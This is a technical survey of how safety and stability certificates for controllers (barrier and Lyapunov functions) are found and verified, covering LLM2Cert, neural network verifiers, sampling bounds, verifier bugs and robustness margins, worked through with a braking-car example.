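*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loop of proposals and counterexamples but replaces the neural certificate with an ordinary formula. A large language model reads a description of the system and writes the formula for h or V, and one for the controller if needed. A program turns the conditions into separate statements to prove and tests them at sampled states. Statements that pass go to SMT solvers, the family of programs that includes dReal, with 30 seconds for each statement, or to Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. For Lean, a language model also writes the proof and receives the error messages if it fails. If a statement remains unproved, the model proposes another certificate, up to five in total.

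One of their systems has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

Both inputs must stay between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model's candidate was h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). The solvers quickly confirmed that the inputs respect their limits, that h is non-negative on the starting states and that it is negative on the unsafe disc. They could not verify the barrier condition on the circle h = 0, because it contains a cosine, which some of the solvers cannot handle, and the only suitable solver ran out of time.

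Lean accepted the third attempt at a proof. On the circle,

dh/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

Since x₁² and x₂² are at most 1 on the circle, the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −½ and ½, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. So dh/dt ≥ 0.3 everywhere on the circle, and the certificate is valid. Unlike the proof for any neural certificate, this one can be checked by hand.

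The collection contains 105 such problems: 80 from the literature, 11 extended versions of these, and 14 new ones. The full run took 2.5 hours.

| Set-up | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal only, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The two kinds of checker fail on different problems. When each was rerun alone on the 81 successful certificates, with 15 minutes per statement, the solvers proved all 41 with polynomial formulas but only 18 of the other 40. Lean proved 30 of the 41 and 34 of the 40, and took minutes where the solvers took seconds.

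Five older tools could together attempt 51 of the problems. They solved 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those results met the exact conditions Cao and colleagues required, which allowed no skipped ball around the target and no numerical tolerance. LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51. FOSSIL did well on the benchmarks in the set-based paper but solved only 8 of the 49 problems it could attempt here. Any success rate in this field therefore depends in good part on the choice of problems, and the people who built LLM2Cert chose these.

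The proofs don't depend on whether the language model understands control theory, because a bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate. The model's understanding does affect how well the success rate carries over to new systems. The full system solved 83% of the problems from the literature and 57% of the new ones. The model may have seen published certificates for the problems from the literature during its training. But the new problems also have more state variables, which could explain the gap too, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

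## How is a trained certificate checked?

A candidate certificate is false if a single state violates its conditions, so checking one means searching for such a state. For a control barrier function h, this is a state in the stated region where

h ≥ 0 and dh/dt < −αh for every permitted input

or an unsafe state where h ≥ 0. If the search finds none, the candidate may be valid, or the search may have missed the bad state, because no program can try infinitely many states one at a time. A verifier therefore has to rule out whole regions.

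*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN first runs a quick search for violations using projected gradient descent. It takes a large batch of states, moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, and pulls back any that leave the region. It tries to compute a proof only if this search finds no violation. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or, if the time runs out, "unknown".

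### Ruling out a whole interval

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ from the previous section has the Lyapunov function V = x², with

dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴

Suppose we want to prove that dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴ is negative for every x from 0.2 to 0.8. On this interval, x² is at least 0.04 and x⁴ is at most 0.41, so dV/dt is at most −0.08 + 0.82 = 0.74. This bound is too loose to prove that dV/dt is negative, although the true maximum is −0.077. It is loose because it takes x² from the left end of the interval and x⁴ from the right end, and no x is at both ends. Cutting the interval in half gives a tighter bound on each half because the ends are closer together.

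| Interval | Upper bound on dV/dt |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | −0.050 |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | −0.14 |
| 0.65 to 0.8 | −0.026 |

The last four intervals cover the whole range and have negative bounds, so the condition holds at every x between 0.2 and 0.8. With more state variables, the intervals become boxes, but the procedure is the same.

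### General-purpose solvers

The SMT solver dReal does much the same for arbitrary formulas, including those with sines, exponentials and tanh. It discards boxes that cannot contain a violation and splits the rest. Its proofs are sound, but because it allows a numerical tolerance, it may report violations that are not real. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, note that for polynomial dynamics and a ReLU network, the solver Z3 can decide exactly whether a violation exists.

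Mixed-integer programming handles ReLU networks by giving each neuron a switch. Let z be the neuron's input, which lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and let y = max(0, z) be its output. With a variable a that must be 0 or 1, four linear inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Linear constraints encode each ReLU neuron, with input z and output y, using a binary switch a. They force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver then looks for the worst violation of the certificate's conditions over all states and switch settings. A network with 30 undecided neurons has about a billion settings, though the solver can usually discard most of them in large groups. The method also needs piecewise linear dynamics. If an engineer approximates a sine with straight segments, the proof covers only the approximation unless it also accounts for the approximation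 error.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of both approaches mainly to their limited use of parallel computation on graphics processors.

### Following the edge of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is a linear function, h = w·x + b, wherever the same set of its units is active. The edge h = 0 therefore consists of flat pieces. On each piece the gradient of h is the constant vector w, so dh/dt is w·f(x), where f(x) is the rate of change of the state. A verifier can list the pieces and check dh/dt on each one.

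The joints between pieces need care because h generally has no gradient there. Software usually takes the slope of max(0, z) at z = 0 to be 0, which can give the wrong slope for h. For example, the network h = max(0, −x) − max(0, x) equals −x everywhere, so its safe set is x ≤ 0 and its true slope is −1. At the edge x = 0, however, the software computes a slope of 0, so dh/dt appears to be 0 whatever the dynamics are. A check there would pass even for dx/dt = 1, which moves the state out of the set. Ren and colleagues criticise earlier verifiers for relying on a convention of this kind.

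Zhang and co-authors avoided the convention in 2023 with an exact geometric condition on the directions in which the state can move at a joint. Their method has to examine every combination of pieces that meet, and k pieces have 2ᵏ − 1 combinations. Their later training method, SEEV, keeps the number of pieces along the edge small. Ren and colleagues showed that the combinations are unnecessary. Under mild conditions on h, the set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when w·f(x) ≥ 0 on every flat piece of the edge, joints included. Pieces that touch the edge only at a corner don't count. Their check has three steps:

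1. Take one state with h > 0 and one with h < 0, and repeatedly halve the line between them until it is very short. The edge crosses this line, which gives a first piece.
2. Find the sides of the piece through which the edge continues, and move to the neighbouring pieces. Repeat until no new ones appear.
3. On each piece, search for the lowest value of w·f(x). A negative value disproves the certificate. If the search finds none and the dynamics are nonlinear, dReal must prove that none exists.

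Step 2 finds every piece only if the edge is connected, which Ren and colleagues assume. They tested 24 trained networks on four systems, and the table shows some of the results. The times are presumably in seconds, but the paper gives no unit.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time | Result | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 4 | valid | valid, 24 |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 + 96 | 774 | false | unknown, 1,645 |
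| Complex | 3 | 96 + 96 | 19,686 | valid | out of memory |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | 9,993 | valid | out of memory |
| Decay | 6 | 20 | 19,842 | valid | out of memory |
| Decay | 6 | 12 + 12 | 31,113 | false | out of memory |

Seven of the 24 networks were false certificates. The 2023 method could confirm only five of the valid ones, all for the system with two state variables, and could not disprove any of the false ones. The exact test is still slow: it took five and a half hours to check a network with only 20 neurons for a system with six state variables.

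### Bound propagation

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It replaces each activation function with two straight lines, one above it and one below it, and so keeps track of how the parts of a formula depend on the same state. Suppose the verifier must prove that

F = 1.2 + x − max(0, x)

is positive for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest x, −1, with the highest value of max(0, x), 1, and gets F ≥ −0.8. But on this interval max(0, x) never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, so

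F ≥ 1.2 + x − (x + 1)/2 = 0.7 + x/2 ≥ 0.2

This is the exact minimum, and the proof needed no splitting.

For a whole network, α,β-CROWN works backwards from the output. At each neuron it substitutes the upper or the lower line, depending on the sign of the weight, until only a linear function of the state is left. The minimum of that function over a box is easy to compute. The pass takes about as long as computing one gradient. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the box, often along the variable whose coefficient times its range is largest, because the linear function changes most along that variable. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

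Barrier conditions are harder, since dh/dt multiplies the gradient of the network by the dynamics, and a product of two linear functions is no longer linear. The standard remedy is the McCormick relaxation. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, used this linearity to bound the gradients of networks with smooth activations such as tanh. They approximated the dynamics linearly, with a proven bound on the error. They divided the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, because boxes are poorly suited to how the barrier condition mixes the state variables. They then ran dReal on the same networks.

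| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result given |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result given |

On the benchmarks where both methods finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster, running on a graphics card from 2016. All six certificates passed. The first and last networks are the same size, but the last needed 2,000 times as many regions, so network size is a poor predictor of how much computation the check needs. The regions were smallest where h or the barrier condition was close to zero. The benchmarks were small systems, including a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables.

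### The condition vanishes at the target

A Lyapunov function has V = 0 and dV/dt = 0 at the target, so even a slightly loose upper bound on dV/dt is positive there. In the interval example, the bound for x between 0 and b is 0 + 2b⁴, which is positive however small b is. A program that kept splitting intervals would always have one left that it couldn't verify, the one touching the target.

The usual remedy is to exclude a small core around the target from the check, as the dReal proofs in the previous section did. Li and colleagues define the core as the states with V < c₁ and check dV/dt ≤ −κV only where V lies between c₁ and c₂. A system that starts with V ≤ c₂ then enters the core within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ seconds and stays there, provided it cannot leave the checked region first.

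A second remedy is a small tolerance. The tutorial's example code, for a system that moves in discrete steps, accepts V(next) < 0.9V + 10⁻⁶. This tolerance is harmless because repeated steps still bring V down to about 10⁻⁵, where the tolerance cancels the 10% decrease. The tutorial also states a simplified condition without the factor 0.9, which with the same tolerance is V(next) < V + 10⁻⁶. That version does not prove convergence, because V could rise at every step, by as much as 1 over a million steps.

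In some cases a verifier can prove the condition right up to the target. If V = |x| in the example, then for x between 0 and 0.9 we have x³ ≤ 0.81x, so dV/dt = −x + x³ ≤ −0.19x, which is negative everywhere except at the target. This works because the target is at the end of the interval, where the linear bound can be exactly zero. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN to favour cuts through the target.

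### A valid box is not an invariant box

Verifiers check boxes, but a Lyapunov condition that holds throughout a box does not keep the system inside it. Consider

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + 5x₂, dx₂/dt = −5x₁ − 0.1x₂

with V = x₁² + x₂². Here dV/dt = −0.2V, so the condition holds at every state of the square where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, except at the target. The state spirals inwards, but from (0.9, 0.9) it swings out through the right-hand side of the square after about 0.02 seconds. If the dynamics are different out there, or there is a wall, the check has missed it. Only the sublevel set V < 1, a circle that just touches the sides, is certain to be invariant. It covers 79% of the square. With eight state variables the corresponding ball would fill only 1.6% of the box.

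The usual method, which checks the whole box and then keeps the largest sublevel set inside it, gives up the rest of the box. Yang and colleagues require V to decrease only inside the set they certify, which can then be larger. Their condition for systems with discrete steps requires that at every state of the box

V ≥ ρ, or V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V and the next state is in the box

where ρ and κ are positive constants. The certified set is the part of the box where V < ρ. From any state in it, V decreases and the next state is in the box, so the next state is in the set too. For a system that moves by x(next) = 0.9x, with V as above, this certifies the whole square instead of the circle. The verifier finds the largest workable ρ by trial, halving the gap between a value that passes and one that fails.

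The requirement on the next state matters because a discrete system can jump out of the box to a point where V is low. In continuous time, the corresponding requirement is that the motion does not point outwards anywhere on the sides of the box where V ≤ c₂.

Barrier functions have the same problem if the set h ≥ 0 reaches the edge of the box. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues check covers only states inside the box. For the cart and pole, the safe set limits the cart's position, but only the box limits the pole's angle. The formula alone therefore doesn't rule out the pole tipping past the box's angle limit.

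### Controllers that see only sensor readings

The certificates so far are for controllers that receive the full state. A real controller often receives only sensor readings, a setup called output feedback. It then needs an observer, a second program that estimates the state from the readings. The state of the closed loop now consists of the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. A verifier has to bound the dynamics, sensor, observer, controller and V all at once.

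Yang and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to certify neural controllers with neural observers in this setting. They trained all the parts together on counterexamples found by projected gradient descent and ran the computationally intensive verifier only at the end. For the quadrotor, training with the old whole-box condition failed because the gradient search kept finding violations.

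| System | What the controller sees | Variables to check | Certificate | Controller neurons | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | network (16, 16, 8) | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 33 s |
| Car following a path | full state | 2 | network (16, 16, 8) | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 39 s |
| Flat quadrotor | full state | 6 | quadratic | 8, 8 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | quadratic | 8, 8, 8 | 94 s |
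| Flat quadrotor | six lidar distances | 8 | quadratic | 8, 8 | 8.9 hours |

The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and measures its distance to the ground along six laser beams. Its certificate is a quadratic function, so the only neural networks in the proof are the controller and the observer, with two layers of eight neurons each. The certified set lies in a box that extends only about 10 cm above and below the target height. The proof assumes noise-free lidar, and the only uncertainty is where the quadrotor starts and how wrong its first estimate is.

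Yang and colleagues also ran their verifier on certificates that Wu and co-authors trained and checked with mixed-integer programming in 2023. The new verifier took 129 seconds on a cart with a pole, compared with 448 for mixed-integer programming, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 on an aircraft with six state variables. It was slower on the pendulum, at 11.3 seconds against 7.8, because startup took most of its time.

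### What sampling can guarantee

Testing random states takes far less computation than any of these proofs, and it gives a statistical bound on the fraction of states that violate the condition. If that fraction is ε, the chance that N independent random states all pass is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). So if a million random states all pass, we can be 99.9999% confident that fewer than 1.4 in 100,000 states violate the condition.

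The states used for the check must be ones the network did not train on, since it will tend to pass at its training states. However, the scenario approach, a set of results about sampling, lets an engineer use the same samples for the search and the guarantee. In its standard form the search must be convex, and a function with d adjustable parameters needs about (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) samples for a confidence of 1 − β. This formula does not apply to training a neural network, which isn't convex.

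A bigger problem is that the guarantee is based on the share of states, regardless of how often the system visits them. For a car with speeds up to 20 m/s, a band 0.0002 m/s wide makes up one state in 100,000. If that band is bad, it can affect every journey, because every car that brakes from 20 m/s to a stop passes through it.

Sampling can become a proof with the margin Kr from the previous section, where every state lies within a distance r of a sample and K limits how fast the condition changes. The limit K must itself be proven. The false certificate for the car,

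h = d − v²/16 + 3 sin²(πv/2)

shows what happens otherwise. Under full braking its dh/dt is −37.7 sin(πv), which is zero at every even speed. Someone who samples only even speeds and estimates K from the results gets K = 0 and concludes that the condition holds everywhere. The true K is about 118, so between samples 2 m/s apart nothing follows from the test. Multiplying the sizes of a network's weight matrices gives a proven K for the network itself, but usually a very large one, which then demands a very fine grid.

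The method also fails on the car's correct certificate, h = d − v²/16, because it has no margin at the edge, so no grid is fine enough. An engineer could add a margin by assuming the brakes provide 7.5 m/s² instead of the available 8, which gives h = d − v²/15. Under full braking, dh/dt is then v/15, which is positive at every speed above zero. However, the car at 20 m/s must stay at least 26.7 m from the wall instead of 25 m.

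### Errors in the verifier

A correct method can still give a wrong result if the program has a bug. When Yang and colleagues reran the 2023 code for the aircraft with six state variables, they found that it had checked the wrong region. It should have checked the box in which every variable lies between −1 and 1, except for a small core where all six are below 0.1 in size. The code took the minimum of the six sizes instead of the maximum, so it skipped every state in which any variable was below 0.1 in size, or 47% of the box instead of a millionth. Wu and co-authors corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected version to finish training for this aircraft. They also mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems in Chang and colleagues' 2019 work for systems with more than two state variables, which would include the ducted fan and the balancing robot.

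Optimisation software can cause another kind of error. A proof may require the lowest value of dh/dt on some region, but for nonlinear dynamics many solvers find only a local minimum. If that local minimum is non-negative but the true minimum is negative, the check passes when it should fail. Ren and colleagues criticise the 2023 method for ReLU networks for this. They use such solvers only to disprove certificates, since any negative value is enough for that, and use dReal for the proofs, which is safer but slower.

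Rounding matters too, because the theorems are about real numbers and computers store only some digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while the same sum in a different order gives 1. A condition could therefore be violated even when its computed lower bound is 0.0000001. The verifier and the controller may also add the terms in the same network in different orders and get different outputs. One repair is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up at each operation, which makes the calculation slower and the bounds looser. Another is to require a margin larger than any possible rounding error, which shrinks the certified region and doesn't work at the target, where there is no margin.

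One way to test a verifier is to give it certificates known to be false. Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples contain networks that violate their conditions at a state that the designers know but a gradient search is unlikely to find. A verifier that reports "verified" on one of these networks has a bug. Passing the benchmark is weaker evidence, since a bug may affect only operations or network shapes that it doesn't contain.

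A stronger fix is to have the verifier output its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. For the interval example, the proof is the last four rows of the table, which anyone can check by hand. LLM2Cert gets this kind of assurance from Lean, but for short formulas. For a network with three million regions, the second program would have to recompute the bounds for every region, preferably in exact arithmetic. It still would not detect that someone had specified the wrong box.

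### Checking while the system runs

A program can also test the certificate during operation, at the states the machine actually visits. This takes very little computation, since it needs only the value of h and its rate of change at one state. But the alarm may come too late. For example, the false certificate accepts the car at 19 m/s with 19.6 m of road left, which is too little to stop. The false h is only 0.04 there, so under full braking it falls below zero within a hundredth of a second and the program raises the alarm, but the car still crashes.

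To warn earlier, the program has to predict which states the machine could reach. It can compute a box that contains every state reachable in, for example, the next second, and run a verifier on that box alone. This avoids checking the whole state space in advance, but the verifier must keep up with the controller. In experiments by Vertovec and colleagues, the verifier could check between 600 and 1,400 regions a second for networks with two layers of 64 neurons. That is three to seven regions per update for a controller that updates 200 times a second, although newer hardware would manage more. The guarantee also has a time limit again, and a failed check is useful only if the machine can still do something safe.

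Engineers often add a simple fallback controller with its own verified certificate. The neural controller acts as long as the next state stays within the fallback's certified set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. This guarantees safety without a time limit, and the neural controller needs no certificate of its own. However, it also confines the machine to the fallback's certified set, which may be small if the fallback is a linear controller.

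## What happens when the model of the system is wrong?

On a wet road the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s², while the certificate h = d − v²/16 relies on 8 m/s². Suppose the car is at the certified edge, 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the filter brakes as hard as it can. According to the model, h stays at zero. The real rate of change is

dh/dt = −v − (v/8)(−4) = −v/2

which is −10 m/s at first. The car hits the wall about a second and a half later at 14 m/s. The right certificate for the wet road is h = d − v²/8, which requires 50 m at 20 m/s.

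If engineers know a bound on the model's error, they can extend the proof to cover it, but the safe set gets smaller. For example, a driver who relies on the wet-road certificate all year has to keep 50 m away on dry days too.

### The margin

Let the real rate of change of the state be the model's rate plus an unknown vector w, whose length is at most δ. By the chain rule,

real dh/dt = model dh/dt + ∇h · w

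If the gradient ∇h has length at most L, the last term is never below −Lδ. Suppose the filter enforces

model dh/dt ≥ −αh + Lδ

Then the real dh/dt is at least −αh, and the two-line proof holds for the real system. The extra term Lδ is the margin.

Suppose a small robot's motors set its speed directly, so that dx/dt = u + w, where x is its distance from a wall in metres and w is a drift of up to 0.2 m/s caused by a sloping floor. Let h = x and α = 1, so L = 1 and the margin is 0.2. Without the margin, the filter allows any u ≥ −x. If the controller always drives toward the wall as fast as the filter allows and the floor slopes that way, then dx/dt = −x − 0.2, and the robot hits the wall. With the margin, the filter requires u ≥ −x + 0.2, and x never falls below zero. The drawback is that on a level floor the robot stops 0.2 m short of the wall.

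The same repair fails for the car. The gradient of h is (1, −v/8), and the missing 4 m/s² of braking affects only the speed, so the margin is v/2. At the edge, the tightened condition is −v(1 + u/8) ≥ v/2, which means u ≤ −12. The car cannot brake that hard even on a dry road. A margin works only if the inputs can do more at the edge than the original condition requires, and this h already requires all of the car's braking there. The engineer therefore has to change h itself. The largest possible safe set, which Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, has the same weakness, because staying inside it also takes all the available control at the edge.

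### How far the system can stray without a margin

If the filter has no margin, the real system still satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh − Lδ = −α(h + Lδ/α)

The function H = h + Lδ/α satisfies dH/dt ≥ −αH, so the set H ≥ 0 is forward invariant by the usual proof. The system may leave the set h ≥ 0, but it cannot go past h = −Lδ/α. This property, called input-to-state safety, means that a small error causes only a small violation. Without a wall to stop it, the robot would go 20 cm too far with α = 1 and 2 cm too far with α = 10.

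The violation is harmless if no unsafe state has h ≥ −Lδ/α. For instance, the engineer can measure x from a line 0.3 m in front of the wall. The robot may cross the line by up to 0.2 m, but it never touches the wall. If h = 0 at the wall itself, the larger set contains unsafe states, and the theorem does not rule out a crash.

The argument also works only if the barrier condition holds in the extra strip, where h is between −Lδ/α and 0. The robot can meet the condition there because it can always reverse, but the car can't because its brakes are too weak. With α = 1 and an error of at most 10 m/s in dh/dt, the formula would give a lower limit of h = −10, but on the wet road h is −12.5 when the car hits the wall.

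Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, designed a margin that keeps the original set for small errors and a slightly larger one for bigger errors. They consider an error of size up to e in the input itself. Let y be the length of the gradient of dh/dt with respect to u, which measures how strongly the input affects h. With a margin of γ₁y + γ₂y², the real system satisfies

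dh/dt ≥ −αh + γ₁y + γ₂y² − ey

If e ≤ γ₁, the last three terms add up to at least zero, and the original set stays invariant. If e is larger, their sum is lowest at y = (e − γ₁)/(2γ₂), where it equals −(e − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). The invariant set is then

h ≥ −(e − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂)

With γ₁ = γ₂ = α = 1, an input error of 1 causes no safety violation, and an error of 2 lets h fall to −0.25. The filter can run without a value for e, which is needed only to calculate the guarantee. Earlier methods used only one of the two terms. The linear term alone protects the original set for errors up to a threshold but guarantees nothing for larger ones. The quadratic term alone limits the size of the violation, but if there is any error, it generally cannot guarantee that the system stays in the original set.

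Every control barrier function can have this margin if the inputs are unlimited. When inputs are limited, Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest starting with small γ₁ and γ₂ and raising them until the inputs reach their limits, which happens immediately for the car at its edge.

### Wrong parameters and missing dynamics

A wrong parameter is often the easiest error to handle, because the engineer may know its range. Suppose the brakes deliver θ times what the filter requests, with θ anywhere between 0.5 and 1. For a given state and input, dh/dt is linear in θ, so its lowest value is at one end of the range, and checking both ends covers every value in between. Under full braking, h = d − v²/8 has dh/dt = 0 at θ = 0.5 and dh/dt = v at θ = 1. With p uncertain parameters, each with its own range, there are 2ᵖ combinations of extremes to check, and the same input has to pass every check.

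Dawson, Qin and colleagues, in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, built this idea into training. They trained one network V as both a Lyapunov and a barrier function. Their loss penalises violations of the decrease condition for each of several sets of parameters, and their filter enforces the condition for all the sets at once. They then simulated each system with parameters drawn at random from the range. The table shows the share of runs that stayed safe, next to results for robust model-predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead and allows for a bounded disturbance.

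| System | State variables | Learned certificate | Planning, 0.1 s steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Drone landing close to the ground | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Segway | 4 | 100% | 21% |
| Satellite approaching another | 4 | 100% | 39% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 83% | 53% |

The comparison somewhat favors the learned certificate, because the planner had to use a linear approximation of each system. A true certificate for the whole range would allow no violations, but the 83% is possible because Dawson and colleagues trained on sampled states and did not verify the result. Their plots show small regions where the condition fails, and their filter may relax the condition when no input satisfies it.

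Missing dynamics are harder to allow for than a wrong number, because they can cause errors that are large but brief. Suppose the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond. During that time the model's deceleration is wrong by the full 8 m/s². If the engineer covers this error with a limit δ that applies at all times, the car has no brakes in the worst case, and no useful certificate exists. It is much better to add the 6 m the car travels during the delay at 20 m/s to its stopping distance, or to make the braking force a third state variable.

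### Does a minimal filter keep the system near the edge?

If the controller keeps pushing toward the wall, a filter that changes its input as little as possible applies the most dangerous input that the condition allows. The condition then holds with equality, dh/dt = −αh, so h shrinks to about 5% of its starting value in 3/α seconds. The system therefore ends up near the edge of the safe set, where model errors matter most.

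The following calculation shows how much this can matter on the wet road. The car approaches at 20 m/s under a controller designed to hold its speed. The filter uses the dry-road certificate, and the brakes deliver the deceleration it commands, up to 4 m/s².

| α | Braking starts at | Spare road h when the request passes 4 m/s² | Speed at that moment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 m | 15.3 m | 15.3 m/s | almost stops, 0.7 m from the wall |
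| 1 | 45 m | 9.1 m | 18.2 m/s | hits the wall at 9.6 m/s |
| 2 | 35 m | 4.8 m | 19.2 m/s | hits the wall at 12 m/s |

All three filters are safe on a dry road. A small α makes the car brake earlier, which gives some protection against unplanned errors, but this protection is incidental and not guaranteed. A car approaching at 30 m/s with the α = 0.5 filter would hit the wall at about 11.5 m/s.

For the robot, by contrast, a larger α reduced the violation, because the robot can recover from outside the set and a larger α makes it push back harder. The car cannot recover, so its safety depends only on how much room it has left when the error appears.

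Published evidence on this point is indirect. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor extending 1 m to each side of its centre line, with a controller that tried to follow a path swinging 2 m to each side. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a controller that always accelerated toward the boundary at full power. In both simulations, the filter without a margin let the system cross the boundary. These controllers were chosen to be difficult, so we can't infer from these results how often an ordinary controller would push the system to the edge.

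Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the margin has its full size at and beyond the edge of the set, where it matters most, and shrinks as h grows. The robot can then move more freely in the middle of the set.

### Delay between updates

A digital filter computes an input and holds it for a short time τ before computing the next one. The barrier condition, dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, may hold at the start of this interval and fail before its end. If the state moves at a speed of at most M, it travels at most Mτ between updates. If dh/dt + αh, with the input held fixed, changes by at most K per unit of distance, it can drop by at most KMτ in that time. Requiring dh/dt + αh to be at least KMτ at each update therefore ensures that the condition holds until the next one.

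A simpler repair works for the car. When the filter updates every 0.1 seconds, it lets the car coast until the next update only if h ≥ 0.1v. At 20 m/s this margin is 2 m, so the car needs 27 m instead of 25 m. At 200 updates a second, it would need only 10 cm extra.

Another approach is to write the condition for discrete steps from the start, for example

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

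If h starts at or above zero, it stays there at every update, but the guarantee doesn't cover the time between updates. A drone flying at 20 m/s moves 2 m in 0.1 seconds, so it could go through a wall 1 m thick and be in free air at every update. For the braking car, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/8) cannot change sign while u is constant. Between two updates, h therefore always lies between its values at those updates, so it also stays at or above zero.

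### Errors in the estimated state

Suppose the car's distance sensor may read 1 m too long and its speedometer 1 m/s too low. At the edge, with 25 m left at 20 m/s, the filter computes

h = 26 − 19²/16 = 3.4

and finds 3.4 m of spare road where there is none. The repair is to use the worst state that fits the readings. When the instruments show 20 m/s, the car may be doing 21 m/s, which takes 27.6 m to stop. With another metre for the distance error, the reading must be at least 28.6 m.

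For more complicated systems, Nanayakkara and colleagues convert the estimation error into an input error. The filter computes the control input from the estimated state, so the input differs slightly from the one it would compute for the true state. If the filter's output changes by at most K per unit of distance between states, an estimation error of δ changes the input by at most Kδ. The original set stays invariant as long as Kδ ≤ γ₁. Increasing γ₁ allows a larger input error, but it also makes the filter react more sharply to small changes in the state, which raises K. Beyond some point, increasing γ₁ reduces the estimation error that the filter can tolerate.

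In the corridor simulation, the estimate always placed the robot deeper inside the safe set than it was. An error size of 0.1 was enough to push h below zero under the plain filter and, by a smaller margin, under a filter with only the quadratic term. Filters with both terms kept h above zero up to a larger error. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of 0.1, however, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and barely followed its path. Similarly, a simulated Segway with an error of 0.2 left the safe set under the plain filter but stayed inside it under a filter with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.

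An older method, the measurement-robust control barrier function, uses a known limit on the estimation error and adds a margin of

δ(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖)

where K₁, K₂ and K₃ limit how quickly the terms of the barrier condition change with the state. It keeps the original set invariant if the limit is right, but it imposes its condition only for estimates consistent with a state inside the set. Nanayakkara and colleagues compared the two methods on a system with one state variable, whose safe set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, starting from x = 1.3. When the error was large enough, the older method let x grow without limit, while theirs kept it bounded. They built this example to show the difference, but the situation is realistic enough, since a gust of wind or a sensor fault can put a real machine outside its safe set.

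### What the margins cost together

The table shows the minimum distance the car's sensor must read for the filter to let the car keep its speed when the speedometer reads 20 m/s. A 5% downhill slope reduces the car's braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s².

| Source of error | Repair | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | h = d − v²/16 | 25 m |
| Downhill slope | plan for 7.5 m/s² | 26.7 m |
| Updates every 0.1 s | add 0.1v | 27 m |
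| Readings off by 1 m and 1 m/s | plan for the worst true state | 28.6 m |
| These three together | all of the above | 32.5 m |
| Wet road | plan for 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| All four together | plan for 3.5 m/s², and so on | 66.1 m |

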